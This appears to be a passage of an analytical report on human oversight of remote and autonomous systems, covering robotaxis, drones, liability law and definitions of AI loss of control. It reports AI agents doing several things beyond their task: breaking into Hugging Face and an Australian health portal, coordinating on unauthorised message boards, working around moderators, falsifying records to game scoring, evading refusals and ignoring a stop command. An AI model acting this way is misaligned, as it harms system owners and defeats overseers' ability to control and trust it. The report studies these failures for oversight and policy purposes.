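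Some developers already work partly in this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls beforehand and planned with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its work afterwards. For the online shop, a developer could confine the agent to a copy of the site, give it credentials that cannot delete customer records and let only a person put the code live. These limits work even when the developer isn't watching and, like Tesla's 10-mile-an-hour cap on remote driving, reduce what a supervisor has to catch in time.

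The main objection is that limits cannot replace a person who can respond, because nobody can foresee every harmful action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents can stay within their permissions while exceeding the scope of the task, and that they look for another route when someone refuses a request. Anthropic describes a case among its staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A rule about who could use the internal drive would not have stopped the public upload.

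People may also avoid committing themselves to limits. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that had to approve or block each action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The rules were very simple and the participants supervised only one simulated day, so this is not a fair test of rules that an expert revises over months. It does show that when a limit sends most decisions back to a person, its effectiveness depends on how well that person answers.

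Baum and colleagues accept much of the objection. They present advance limits as a complement to intervention, and their hand-back conditions are meant to bring in a person when those limits no longer cover the situation. But the software must detect that such a condition has arisen, a weakness shared by Germany's rules for technical supervisors. They also warn that written terms and inspection records can create an illusion of control, and cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks they had not completed. They think a high-risk agent should not be deployed until someone can make oversight of it work.

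How quickly a person must be able to respond depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, lets research agents run overnight and return finished code changes for review by morning. Nobody needs to be awake for this as long as a reviewer can reverse anything the agents are able to do overnight. An agent with permission to change the software of cars already on the road would need somebody on call throughout the night.

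## Who is responsible when the supervisor is elsewhere

When a remotely supervised system hurts someone, the person at the screen is only one of several who might have to answer for it. The others include that person's employer, the company that wrote the software and the owner of the machine. A common argument nevertheless singles out the distant person:

1. Responsibility requires control.
2. The distant person had control of the system.
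3. Therefore the distant person is responsible.

The argument is invalid as stated, because the first premise makes control necessary for responsibility, but the conclusion follows only if it is sufficient. A supervisor who could have stopped a car may still have a good excuse, such as company instructions to let it continue. Robotaxi companies tend to argue instead that the remote assistant is not responsible, because responsibility requires control and the assistant had none. That argument is valid, but it leaves open who is responsible.

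Both arguments rely on the first premise, which is more plausible for some kinds of responsibility than for others. It seems unfair to blame or punish people for events they could not influence, but the law often makes people pay for such events. For example, the Law Commission notes that under English law a remote driver's employer is liable for the driver's negligence, and this liability does not require that a manager could have stopped the vehicle.

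### Control without being nearby

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential account of control at a distance in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues report in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the United Nations expert group on these weapons has replaced it with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

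Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to be near the system or watching it. A robotaxi that reliably slows down near children could meet both conditions with nobody at a screen, so this account differs from the presence test and the supervision capacity test.

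In the Austin incident, the reason for the Waymo car to stay stopped was that children might be crossing the road. The car responded to that reason when it stopped for the school bus, but it drove on after the agent's wrong answer, so tracking failed. Tracing is harder to assess. The agent presumably knew what a stop arm means, but may not have known how the car would use the reply. An engineer would have known how the car would use it, but never saw the bus. If everyone understood only part of the arrangement, the tracing condition was not met.

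A company that sets up a service no one understands well enough to supervise may be at fault for doing so, and it would be odd to conclude that nobody was responsible. The account is therefore more useful for deciding what companies should build than for deciding whom to sue.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that "control" is the wrong word for highly autonomous military systems because it assumes that people manage the machines in detail. They prefer "command". Under mission command, an approach that many Western armed forces endorse, the commander sets the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to make local decisions. Under Australian military doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. A commander can therefore be responsible for an action they did not choose and could not have stopped in time.

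The manager of a robotaxi fleet is in a similar position to a military commander, because the manager decides where the cars may drive, how many assistants are on duty and when to suspend the service. But a soldier who acts recklessly can also be punished, while delegating a decision to software does not create another party who can share the blame.

### The last person to touch the system

The second premise, that the distant person had control, is often doubtful. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for the failure of a complex automated system can fall on a human operator who had limited control over it. Its examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but in Elish's version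 the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Remote work doesn't remove this risk. The agent in the Austin incident was in Michigan, but an investigator can still find a one-word reply in a log much more easily than the meeting where someone decided how to word the question.

The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's description. The safety driver absorbed blame that belonged to Uber, because prosecutors charged her and not the company, whose own failings contributed to the crash. But she probably had time to brake, and if so, she deserved some of the blame.

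Koopman similarly distinguishes mistakes an operator could have avoided from those caused by the working conditions. An operator who arrives for a shift drunk and evades the company's checks has made an avoidable mistake. Another may go wrong because of poor procedures or a confusing screen, and some jobs make mistakes inevitable. Koopman considers it unjust to scapegoat an operator for an inherently unsafe arrangement.

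English driving law does not always separate these cases. It holds learners to the same standard as experienced drivers, and some offences require no fault. For example, if depot staff load a van dangerously, the remote driver commits an offence by using it on the road, even if they had no way to see the load.

The Law Commission therefore proposed a defence for people who drive beyond line of sight for a licensed organisation. They would not be guilty of a driving offence if a competent and careful driver in their circumstances:

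- would not have been aware of the facts that made it an offence; or
- would not have avoided committing it.

Those circumstances include the quality of the signal and the design of the workstation. In one of the Commission's examples, the link fails on a left-hand bend and the car's backup software lets it drift across the white line. The link returns, but an oncoming car hits it before the remote driver can steer back. On the face of it, the remote driver is guilty of dangerous driving, because the car was on the wrong side of the road. Under the proposal, the prosecution would have to prove that a careful remote driver with the same link would have avoided the offence. The defence would probably not help a driver who ignored a clear warning on the screen.

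Some respondents to the consultation worried that this comparison could lower safety standards, and drivers would indeed be easier to excuse if their company's workstations were very poor. The Commission answers that the defence would protect only the employee. The company could still be guilty of using the dangerously loaded van, and the regulator should investigate whenever the defence succeeds.

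Remote assistants already face much less risk of prosecution than drivers, because driving offences do not apply to them. Suppose an assistant tells a car that an object ahead is an empty plastic bag, but it contains concrete. If someone dies, prosecutors could consider gross negligence manslaughter, which requires a serious and obvious risk of death and conduct that is "truly exceptionally bad". They would also have to rule out a fault in the technology as the cause. If someone is badly hurt but survives, English law has no general offence of causing serious injury through negligence.

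An assistant could still be prosecuted under section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, which requires employees to take reasonable care for other people's safety. But where the employer is primarily responsible, the authorities normally act against the employer alone. When they do prosecute both, the penalties can differ greatly. In one case, a driver forgot to apply his handbrake, and his vehicle rolled back and killed another driver. He was fined £1,000, and his company eventually paid £275,000.

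The Commission did not think new offences were needed for remote assistants. Even with its proposed defence, a remote driver and a remote assistant who were equally careless could face very different charges.

### Naming someone in advance

A law can avoid much of the argument about who was in control by naming a responsible party before anything goes wrong.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act assigns responsibility to two parties. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle remains able to drive itself safely and legally. If the vehicle travels with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is to have "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during the journey. Regulations will supply the details. Including detection in the operator's duties makes it harder for the operator to defend itself by saying that the car never signalled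 a problem.

The Law Commission wanted a single operator's licence to cover remote assistance and remote driving, because two licences would duplicate costs and both activities raise the same questions about connections, training and rest breaks. A company that drives vehicles remotely without any self-driving feature would need a separate licence, on similar terms.

In Germany, the main duty falls on the vehicle's keeper, often its owner. The law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that the keeper must ensure that someone performs the technical supervisor's tasks. The keeper may delegate these tasks but is liable for the delegate's fault. The keeper also takes on some of the absent driver's duties, such as making sure that passengers wear seat belts.

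Some American states define by law who or what counts as the operator of an automated vehicle. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for the purpose of assessing compliance with traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. A 2019 Florida law treats the system itself as the operator, regardless of whether anyone is on board. Because software cannot pay damages, Florida needs another rule to identify the person or company that is liable.

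Shipping takes a different approach. While developing a code for autonomous ships, the member states of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, agreed that every such ship should have a human master responsible for it. The master may be ashore but should have the means to intervene when necessary. This is close to the common argument, except that the responsible person must be given control instead of being assumed to have it. If the link to the ship fails in a storm, a master ashore could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for an accident they had little power to prevent.

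The EU's new Product Liability Directive uses "control" in another sense, which includes the ability to supply software updates. The directive covers software as well as physical goods, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect is due to a software update, or to the lack of one needed for safety, that is within their control. A carmaker can therefore have control of a car even if none of its staff are watching it or able to stop it.

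Under the directive, an injured person must still prove that the product was defective, although courts may presume a defect in some technically complex cases. The directive also covers the loss of data, unless the data are used for professional purposes. If a defective software agent deletes someone's family photographs, its maker may have to compensate that person. An online shop that loses its discount records would need to rely on its contract or on other law.

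### One wrong answer under three laws

Suppose a robotaxi stops at temporary traffic lights, but low sun prevents it from detecting whether they are red or green. It sends a request for help to an agent in Manila who works for a contractor. The agent answers "green" when the lights are red. The car sets off and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. The robotaxi company owns the car and developed its software.

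In Britain, the cyclist would probably not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays for injuries that the vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then seek the money from whoever was to blame. The cyclist's position would be weaker if the agent had been driving the car remotely. The Law Commission recommended requiring a single no-fault policy that covers both kinds of driving, partly because it may be hard to establish exactly when control passed between software and a person.

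Going through the red light would also be a traffic infraction under the Automated Vehicles Act, because it would have been an offence if an individual had been in control. The government could require the self-driving entity to change its system, compensate road users or pay a penalty. If a separate company held the operator's licence, the self-driving entity could avoid these sanctions only if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet a licensing requirement. An agent's wrong answer would not be enough by itself, because an agent can make a mistake even when the operator has followed every rule. The exception also would not apply if the software had contributed to the infraction, for example by accepting an answer it should have rejected.

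In Germany, the cyclist could claim from the keeper, which Luther says is strictly liable for damage caused by the vehicle's operation. If the agent was acting as the technical supervisor, the agent would be liable only under general tort law, not the special rules for drivers. A technical supervisor needs a suitable qualification, such as an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, and specific training. If the agent in Manila lacked these, the keeper would also have failed in its own duty, even if the agent's answers were usually good.

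The keeper could try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The cyclist could also bring a product claim, arguing that a car is defective if it enters a junction based on one unchecked answer. Under the new directive, the agent's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the cyclist for a defect.

In Texas, the owner of the driving system would be considered the operator for the red-light violation. But that rule does not determine who compensates the cyclist, who would probably have to prove negligence or a defective product. American companies are often not liable for the negligence of independent contractors, although this can depend on how closely they control the contractor's work. A company that writes the prompts, trains the agents and times their replies may find it hard to deny that control. The court would consider the company's control over the agent separately from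 whether the agent controlled the car.

### What the word "assistant" does

Koopman objects to the industry's use of "assistant" because the word suggests that the person has no responsibility for safety. If companies also say that the computer is in charge, nobody can be held accountable, because a computer is not a legal person and has no established duty of care to other road users. Koopman calls this "accountability laundering".

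The industry replies that the software does the driving and assistants only supply it with information. A company could add that it accepts responsibility for its software, so calling someone an assistant moves accountability to the company instead of removing it.

The Law Commission partly supports the industry, since it does not regard assistants as drivers either, but it expects a self-driving car to be safe and lawful even without an assistant's input. The robotaxi at the temporary lights may well have met that standard, because it could have stayed where it was. But meeting the standard does not ensure that a car is safe when an assistant gives it a wrong answer, and the robotaxi became dangerous when it acted on one.

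Koopman also points out that recognising a traffic light or an object on the road is normally part of driving. That is a good reason to expect care from the people who perform these tasks, but not necessarily to expose them to every criminal charge a driver can face.

Whether the agent counts as a driver or an assistant matters less when the victim does not have to prove fault. In the British and German versions of the case, the cyclist has someone to claim from either way. In Texas, the company might argue that the software reasonably relied on a human and that the human worked for somebody else. The cyclist could then face an expensive dispute about both claims. Koopman thinks companies should settle such disputes among themselves and that victims should not have to untangle human error from product defects.

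### Licences and borders

A regulator can license the individual, the company or both. Koopman wants states and cities to be able to regulate the people in every role, however automated the vehicle is supposed to be. An ordinary driving licence would be a poor test for an assistant who never steers, but knowledge of local signs and traffic rules is clearly relevant. Trilvee, a company that responded to the Law Commission, suggested extra training for remote drivers based abroad, including practice in driving on the other side of the road.

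Even when remote drivers are well trained, the law is hard to enforce if they work abroad. Developers told the Commission that they might put remote driving centres in countries such as Estonia or Belarus, partly to save money. If police suspect that the remote driver of a car on an English road is drunk, they cannot breathalyse someone in another country before the alcohol wears off. British inspectors could not easily check the centre or its staff's rest breaks, and extradition is slow and uncertain. English courts can try a crime if a substantial part of it took place in England. The Commission thinks remote driving on English roads would qualify, but no court had tested the point when it gave its advice.

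It recommended making it a criminal offence to drive a vehicle remotely from abroad, unless an international agreement allows effective enforcement. Police would be able to stop and seize the vehicle, which makes sense because they can reach the vehicle but not a driver who is abroad.

This ban would apply to remote drivers but not to assistants, so the agent in Manila could keep working. Whether a job could move overseas would then depend on the unclear boundary between assistance and driving. The Commission and its Scottish counterpart had earlier recommended requiring licensed operators of driverless vehicles to run their operations within Great Britain. The Automated Vehicles Act's objectives for operator licensing cover good repute, financial standing and competence but not this requirement, although regulations might still add it.

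The Act lets investigators question people abroad. They can require a licensed operator or self-driving entity to arrange an interview with anyone who does, or has done, paid work for it "in whatever capacity". The person needs no other connection with the United Kingdom and can attend by video. A company that fails to take all reasonable steps to arrange the interview commits an offence, unless it proves that it exercised due diligence. With a few exceptions, mainly for offences involving false or withheld information, prosecutors cannot use the person's answers against them.

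The agent in Manila would therefore have less to fear from explaining what was on the screen. But the company only has to take reasonable steps to arrange an interview, and these may fail if the agent has left the contractor.

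## When control counts as lost

A court may take years to decide who was in control of a system that hurt someone. The people at the screens may have only minutes to work out whether they still control it, and what they should do next depends on what has gone wrong. "Loss of control" can refer to at least three failures:

- The link breaks, so the distant person can no longer see or command the system.
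- The people responsible do not know what the system is doing.
- Their intervention has no effect, because the system does not comply or because the command comes too late.

Any of these can happen alone. If a robotaxi loses its connection, the operations centre can do nothing, but a passenger can see where the car is going and may have a button that stops it. An agent may run with nobody monitoring it, even though it is on its developer's servers and staff could shut it down in seconds. The safety researcher whose agent deleted her emails had a working connection and knew what was going wrong, but the agent carried on when she told it to stop.

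Staff usually notice a broken link quickly because the picture freezes, and they also tend to notice when a system ignores them. But when they do not know what a system is doing, they may have no reason to suspect a problem, so this failure can last for weeks.

### When the link breaks

Designers can prepare for a broken link because they know it will happen eventually. The German road traffic act requires a driverless vehicle to put itself in a minimal-risk condition if its radio link breaks. The act defines this as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The vehicle must take account of the traffic and protect its passengers, other road users and bystanders as much as possible.

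The vehicle must do the same if somebody gains unauthorised access to the link. This is a sensible addition because a hijacked link can still carry video and the car can still obey commands, even though they come from the wrong person.

The technical supervisor must then contact the passengers, but if a broken link caused the stop, the supervisor may be able to reach them only by calling a passenger's own phone.

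A drone that loses its link cannot always respond by stopping. Hovering drains the battery, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up. The lost-link procedure is therefore usually a short flight plan set before take-off. A typical small drone waits a few seconds in case the signal returns, climbs to a height that should clear trees and buildings, flies back to its starting point and lands. A larger one may circle in an agreed place so air traffic controllers know where to expect it.

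These plans work only if the aircraft can carry them out. When the drone near Nogales began losing height in 2006, the pilot shut down the ground equipment that maintained the link, so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure. According to the NTSB, the procedure was to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course until contact returned. But the engine had no fuel, so the drone kept descending and crashed.

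### Whether a planned stop is a loss of control

Suppose a robotaxi loses its link, pulls into a lay-by and switches on its hazard lights. Nobody in the operations centre can affect what it does, so the remote staff fail both the direct access test and the supervision capacity test. But it would be odd to call the car out of control, because it is doing what people decided it should do in this situation, and they can predict roughly where they will find it.

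But those people made their decision before seeing the situation. If the dry grass in the lay-by catches fire, nobody at a distance can tell the car to move. The Cruise car in San Francisco also followed a plan when it pulled over after a collision. It dragged a woman along the road because the plan did not allow for someone trapped underneath.

A planned response can therefore replace supervision only in situations its planners anticipated, and only while the system can carry it out. The Cruise car failed the first condition and the Nogales drone failed the second. When both conditions hold, people cannot intervene for a while, but their earlier choice still limits the risk. "Temporarily unsupervised" describes such a system more accurately than "out of control".

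Time also matters. A drone's return flight ends when it lands, perhaps ten minutes later, but a car stopped in a traffic lane becomes more of a problem the longer it stays there, even if stopping was the right decision.

A plan that works for one vehicle can also fail for a fleet. During the San Francisco power cut, each Waymo car that waited for confirmation at a dark traffic light was behaving as its designers intended, but for several hours the company did not have effective control over the obstruction the cars caused together.

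### Three definitions for advanced AI

Losing control of a car or a drone usually means losing influence over where it goes. It is less clear what people must lose before they have lost control of an AI model that can write code, use passwords and run as thousands of copies. Three prominent documents define loss of control differently.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of these models a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act, according to a statement by its chairs published by the Future of Life Institute. The code describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under this definition, control is lost when humans lose that ability, even if no one has been hurt.

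The definition leaves unclear whether people must lose all three abilities or only one. For example, a company might be able to shut a model down at any time but be unable to make it follow instructions. It is also unclear whether people still have an ability if they do not know they need to use it. The word "reliably" suggests that they do not, since a shutdown switch is not a reliable safeguard if staff will use it only after the damage is done. On that reading, the definition is close to the supervision capacity test. It is closer to the direct access test if all that matters is whether the switch works.

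California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models ("frontier models"), instead makes the duty to report depend mainly on harm. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as one kind of "critical safety incident". The law does not define loss of control. This part of the law would not apply if a model escaped every safeguard but hurt nobody.

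Another trigger is harm from a "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of several things, such as evading "the control of its frontier developer or user" or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

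SB 53 has one reporting trigger that does not require harm. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Like the EU definition, this one depends on people's ability to control the system, but it also requires that everyone has lost control and that the loss is very hard to reverse. An agent would not qualify if its developer failed to notice it for a month but then shut it down with one command.

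These documents set different thresholds partly because they have different purposes. The code sets out which risks developers should assess in advance, the Californian trigger determines when they must notify the state, and the international report describes what might happen in the worst case. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control by severity and duration instead of setting a single threshold. Their scale runs from a deviation to a strict loss of control. Such a scale can include serious but recoverable incidents, which the other definitions tend either to miss or to treat as catastrophes.

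### What OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not told them to, and they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

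In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes in detail the warnings its staff received and how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet against the rules | One internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
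| 5 July | Had gained administrator control of a shared server | Staff found the takeover, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again after testing resumed | OpenAI reports no alert at this point |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert at this point |
| 17 July | | After Hugging Face disclosed a breach, OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected |
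| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure | Staff received another alert but did not yet connect it with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | | Staff matched stolen credentials with Hugging Face's findings and stopped the test |

On the direct access test, OpenAI was in control the whole time. The agents ran only in its own research environment, so it never lost the ability to shut them down, as it would have if they had moved to someone else's computers. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

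That access was incomplete. The agents had administrator rights over parts of the same infrastructure, and OpenAI had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, where the harm was happening. Shutting everything down also took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but its staff found another version on 29 July. The company is now developing tools to halt tests across its systems "quickly and conclusively", which suggests it did not have a reliable way to do so in July.

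Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That seems fair, but staff did work out on 27 June that agents were using a shared service as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what this meant. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, people had detected the information but had not interpreted it correctly.

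Interventions also failed. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took down the compromised server, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. A log of these events would record that staff received an alert, responded within a day and applied a fix, even though the fix failed.

OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face by intervening. Wijk and colleagues report that the activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and that they do not know why so many ended then. By the supervision capacity test, OpenAI was not in control of the attack, because nobody there understood what was happening in time to change the outcome.

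This account of who knew what depends almost entirely on OpenAI. The outside researchers spent six days at its offices, but their work did not cover how OpenAI detected the incident or responded to it, and they did not see the company's report before publication. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI set the terms of the review. OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the outside review did not examine this claim.

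The three definitions give different results for this incident. OpenAI could still shut the models down but could not reliably direct them. The agents' instructions limited them to one specified way of completing each task, but many joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. Whether this was a loss of control under the EU definition depends on whether losing one of the abilities it lists is enough.

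The incident was not a loss of control that developers must report under SB 53, since nobody has reported a death or an injury. The law's phrase about cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight fits the incident well, but the damage was apparently far below the law's threshold. It is less clear whether the incident met the trigger for deception. Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would check those records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the records they examined contained some falsified entries, although all the cases they found were small experiments. A regulator would have to decide whether deceiving a scoring system counts as subverting the developer's monitoring, and whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations might not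 help OpenAI, because the company designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

The incident clearly does not count as a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control within days. But it shows why waiting for that threshold before investigating would be unwise. OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, so its ability to regain control did not help Hugging Face.

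OpenAI has since adopted something similar to a lost-link procedure. If its staff receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end agent tests automatically if the people alerted do not respond, much as a driverless car in Germany has to stop when it can no longer reach its supervisor.

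### An agent that nobody noticed for eight weeks

On 18 June 2026, or early on 19 June in Australia, another OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent was researching medical spending and broke into the portal after failing to get the data elsewhere. It read parts of internal files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

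The consequences were limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review its models' past activity. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August.

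OpenAI presumably could have stopped this agent at any moment in June. By August there was probably nothing to stop, because a research task like this one would have finished long before. The company had full access to the agent and evidence of the breach in its records, but it still had no control over the event. Reviewers who checked only whether OpenAI could shut down its agents would have found nothing wrong.

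The Australian government, which ran the portal and could have closed it, also did not notice the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the investigation to examine why the government's systems had failed to detect it. Two organisations therefore had direct access to the machines involved without knowing that they needed to use it.

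A related incident suggests that control depends on who notices the problem. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in June, OpenAI's agents were also using a long-dormant German wiki as a message board, where researchers later found about 17,000 posts. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, an agent posted a way for the others to carry on. Fortune reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI was able to stop the activity as soon as it knew, while the moderators, who already knew, could not.

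### Four cases

The three tests of control also give different results in less dramatic situations. In the table, the robotaxi still has a working link, and anyone can download and run the published model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Case | Presence test | Direct access test | Supervision capacity test | Is control lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone returning home without a link | Nobody passes | Nobody passes until the link returns | Nobody passes, although the route is predictable | For a while, but the plan limits the risk |
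| Stalled robotaxi | At most a passenger within reach of usable controls | Remote staff pass if the car will accept their commands | Remote staff pass only if they can help before the car causes harm | Only if help comes too late or does not work |
| Unnoticed agent on its developer's servers | A technician beside the hardware might pass | The developer passes | Nobody passes | Yes, until somebody notices |
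| Model with published weights | Each user might pass for copies on their own machine | Each user passes for their own copies; the developer does not | A user may pass for their own copies; nobody passes for all of them | By the developer, permanently; by each user, not necessarily |

The drone fails all three tests but is probably the least worrying of the four. The unnoticed agent passes the direct access test and arguably the presence test, yet it could do serious damage before anyone intervened. Counting every failed test as a loss of control would include the drone, and relying on the access test alone would leave out the agent.

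The published model is different because its developer gave up control on purpose. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make people use it, and it cannot recall or shut down the copies that others have downloaded. A person who runs a copy can usually switch it off, but no one can switch off all the copies. If the EU definition refers to the model as a whole, humans lose the ability to shut it down on the day it is published, before anything has gone wrong. If the definition refers to each running copy, publication alone does not remove that ability. The developer's last chance to exercise control is the decision to publish, so a duty to report a loss of control afterwards would come too late to be much use.

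### What should trigger a duty to report

Harm has the advantage of being a clear trigger for reporting, but it should not be the only one. If a law requires a report only after death or injury, a developer could keep quiet about both the Hugging Face attack and the Australian breach. Regulators would learn about dangerous weaknesses only after those weaknesses had hurt somebody.

A broken link would be a poor trigger for the opposite reason, because vehicles lose their signal in tunnels and crowded streets, and a regulator would have to read thousands of reports about cars that stopped safely. The German act makes a better distinction. The vehicle's keeper must store data when something disrupts operation, but does not have to report every disruption. If the manufacturer discovers tampering with a vehicle or its electronics, especially unauthorised access to its radio link, it must notify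 the authorities without delay, even if nobody has been hurt.

A similar rule for software agents could require a report whenever an agent enters or changes a system without the system owner's permission, or gets around a restriction that staff imposed to stop it. For machines, the equivalent would be a planned stop that failed or put other people in danger. Investigators can establish these events from records, and the company does not first have to decide whether it has "lost control", which it will be reluctant to admit.

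The deadline for reporting an incident matters as much as what triggers the report. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a similar 15-day rule had covered the takeover of OpenAI's server that its staff found on 5 July, a report could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A 24-hour limit would have required a report before the attack began, but the report would have helped only if someone had then kept the tests from resuming.

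In the Australian case, a 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI notified the government on 10 September. It would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the problem. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look hard for problems. Regulators could counter this by requiring companies to search their records regularly, or by starting the clock when a careful company would have found the problem.

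The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI emailed its notice to a public inbox for security tips, where government staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a report there would not by itself have helped an agency in Canberra. The company should therefore tell the owner of the affected system directly, before the regulator if necessary, because the owner can fix the vulnerability.

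Companies may object that a low threshold would produce too many trivial reports. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, and some of what it found must have been harmless. Companies may also investigate less if every finding creates legal trouble. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew while writing their report that it might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in future. But letting companies decide what to report has not worked well either. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI did not publicly disclose the wiki incident until outsiders had published it, and then said there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. A narrow legal duty to report would at least provide a clear standard.

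A report should show which kind of failure occurred. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive people. To judge whether people had lost control, a regulator would also need to know when the first warning appeared, who saw it, what they could have done then, what they tried and whether it worked.

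## How rules can check the ability to supervise

The best practical argument for the presence and direct access tests is that inspectors can quickly check whether they are met. An inspector can see at once whether somebody is in the driver's seat and can test a remote stop button in a minute, but cannot see whether the person supervising would notice the car misreading a junction. Rules that are quick to check cost little to enforce, treat every company alike and leave little to argue about in court.

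However, the safety driver in Tempe would have passed such an inspection shortly before the crash. The only way a company can prove that its staff can supervise is to have them do it. A convincing test would cover a specified kind of event under the worst conditions the company expects. The staff would not know they were being tested, and someone outside the company could check the result. Regulators have several tools that each provide part of such a test.

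### The written case for safety

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that an operation is safe. The Law Commission wants one from every organisation that plans to drive vehicles remotely, because nobody yet knows enough to set universal standards for mobile networks or workstations. Each company would have to show that its own plan is safe, which should be easier for slow pods in a confined area than for heavy lorries on a motorway. The Commission lists ten matters to cover:

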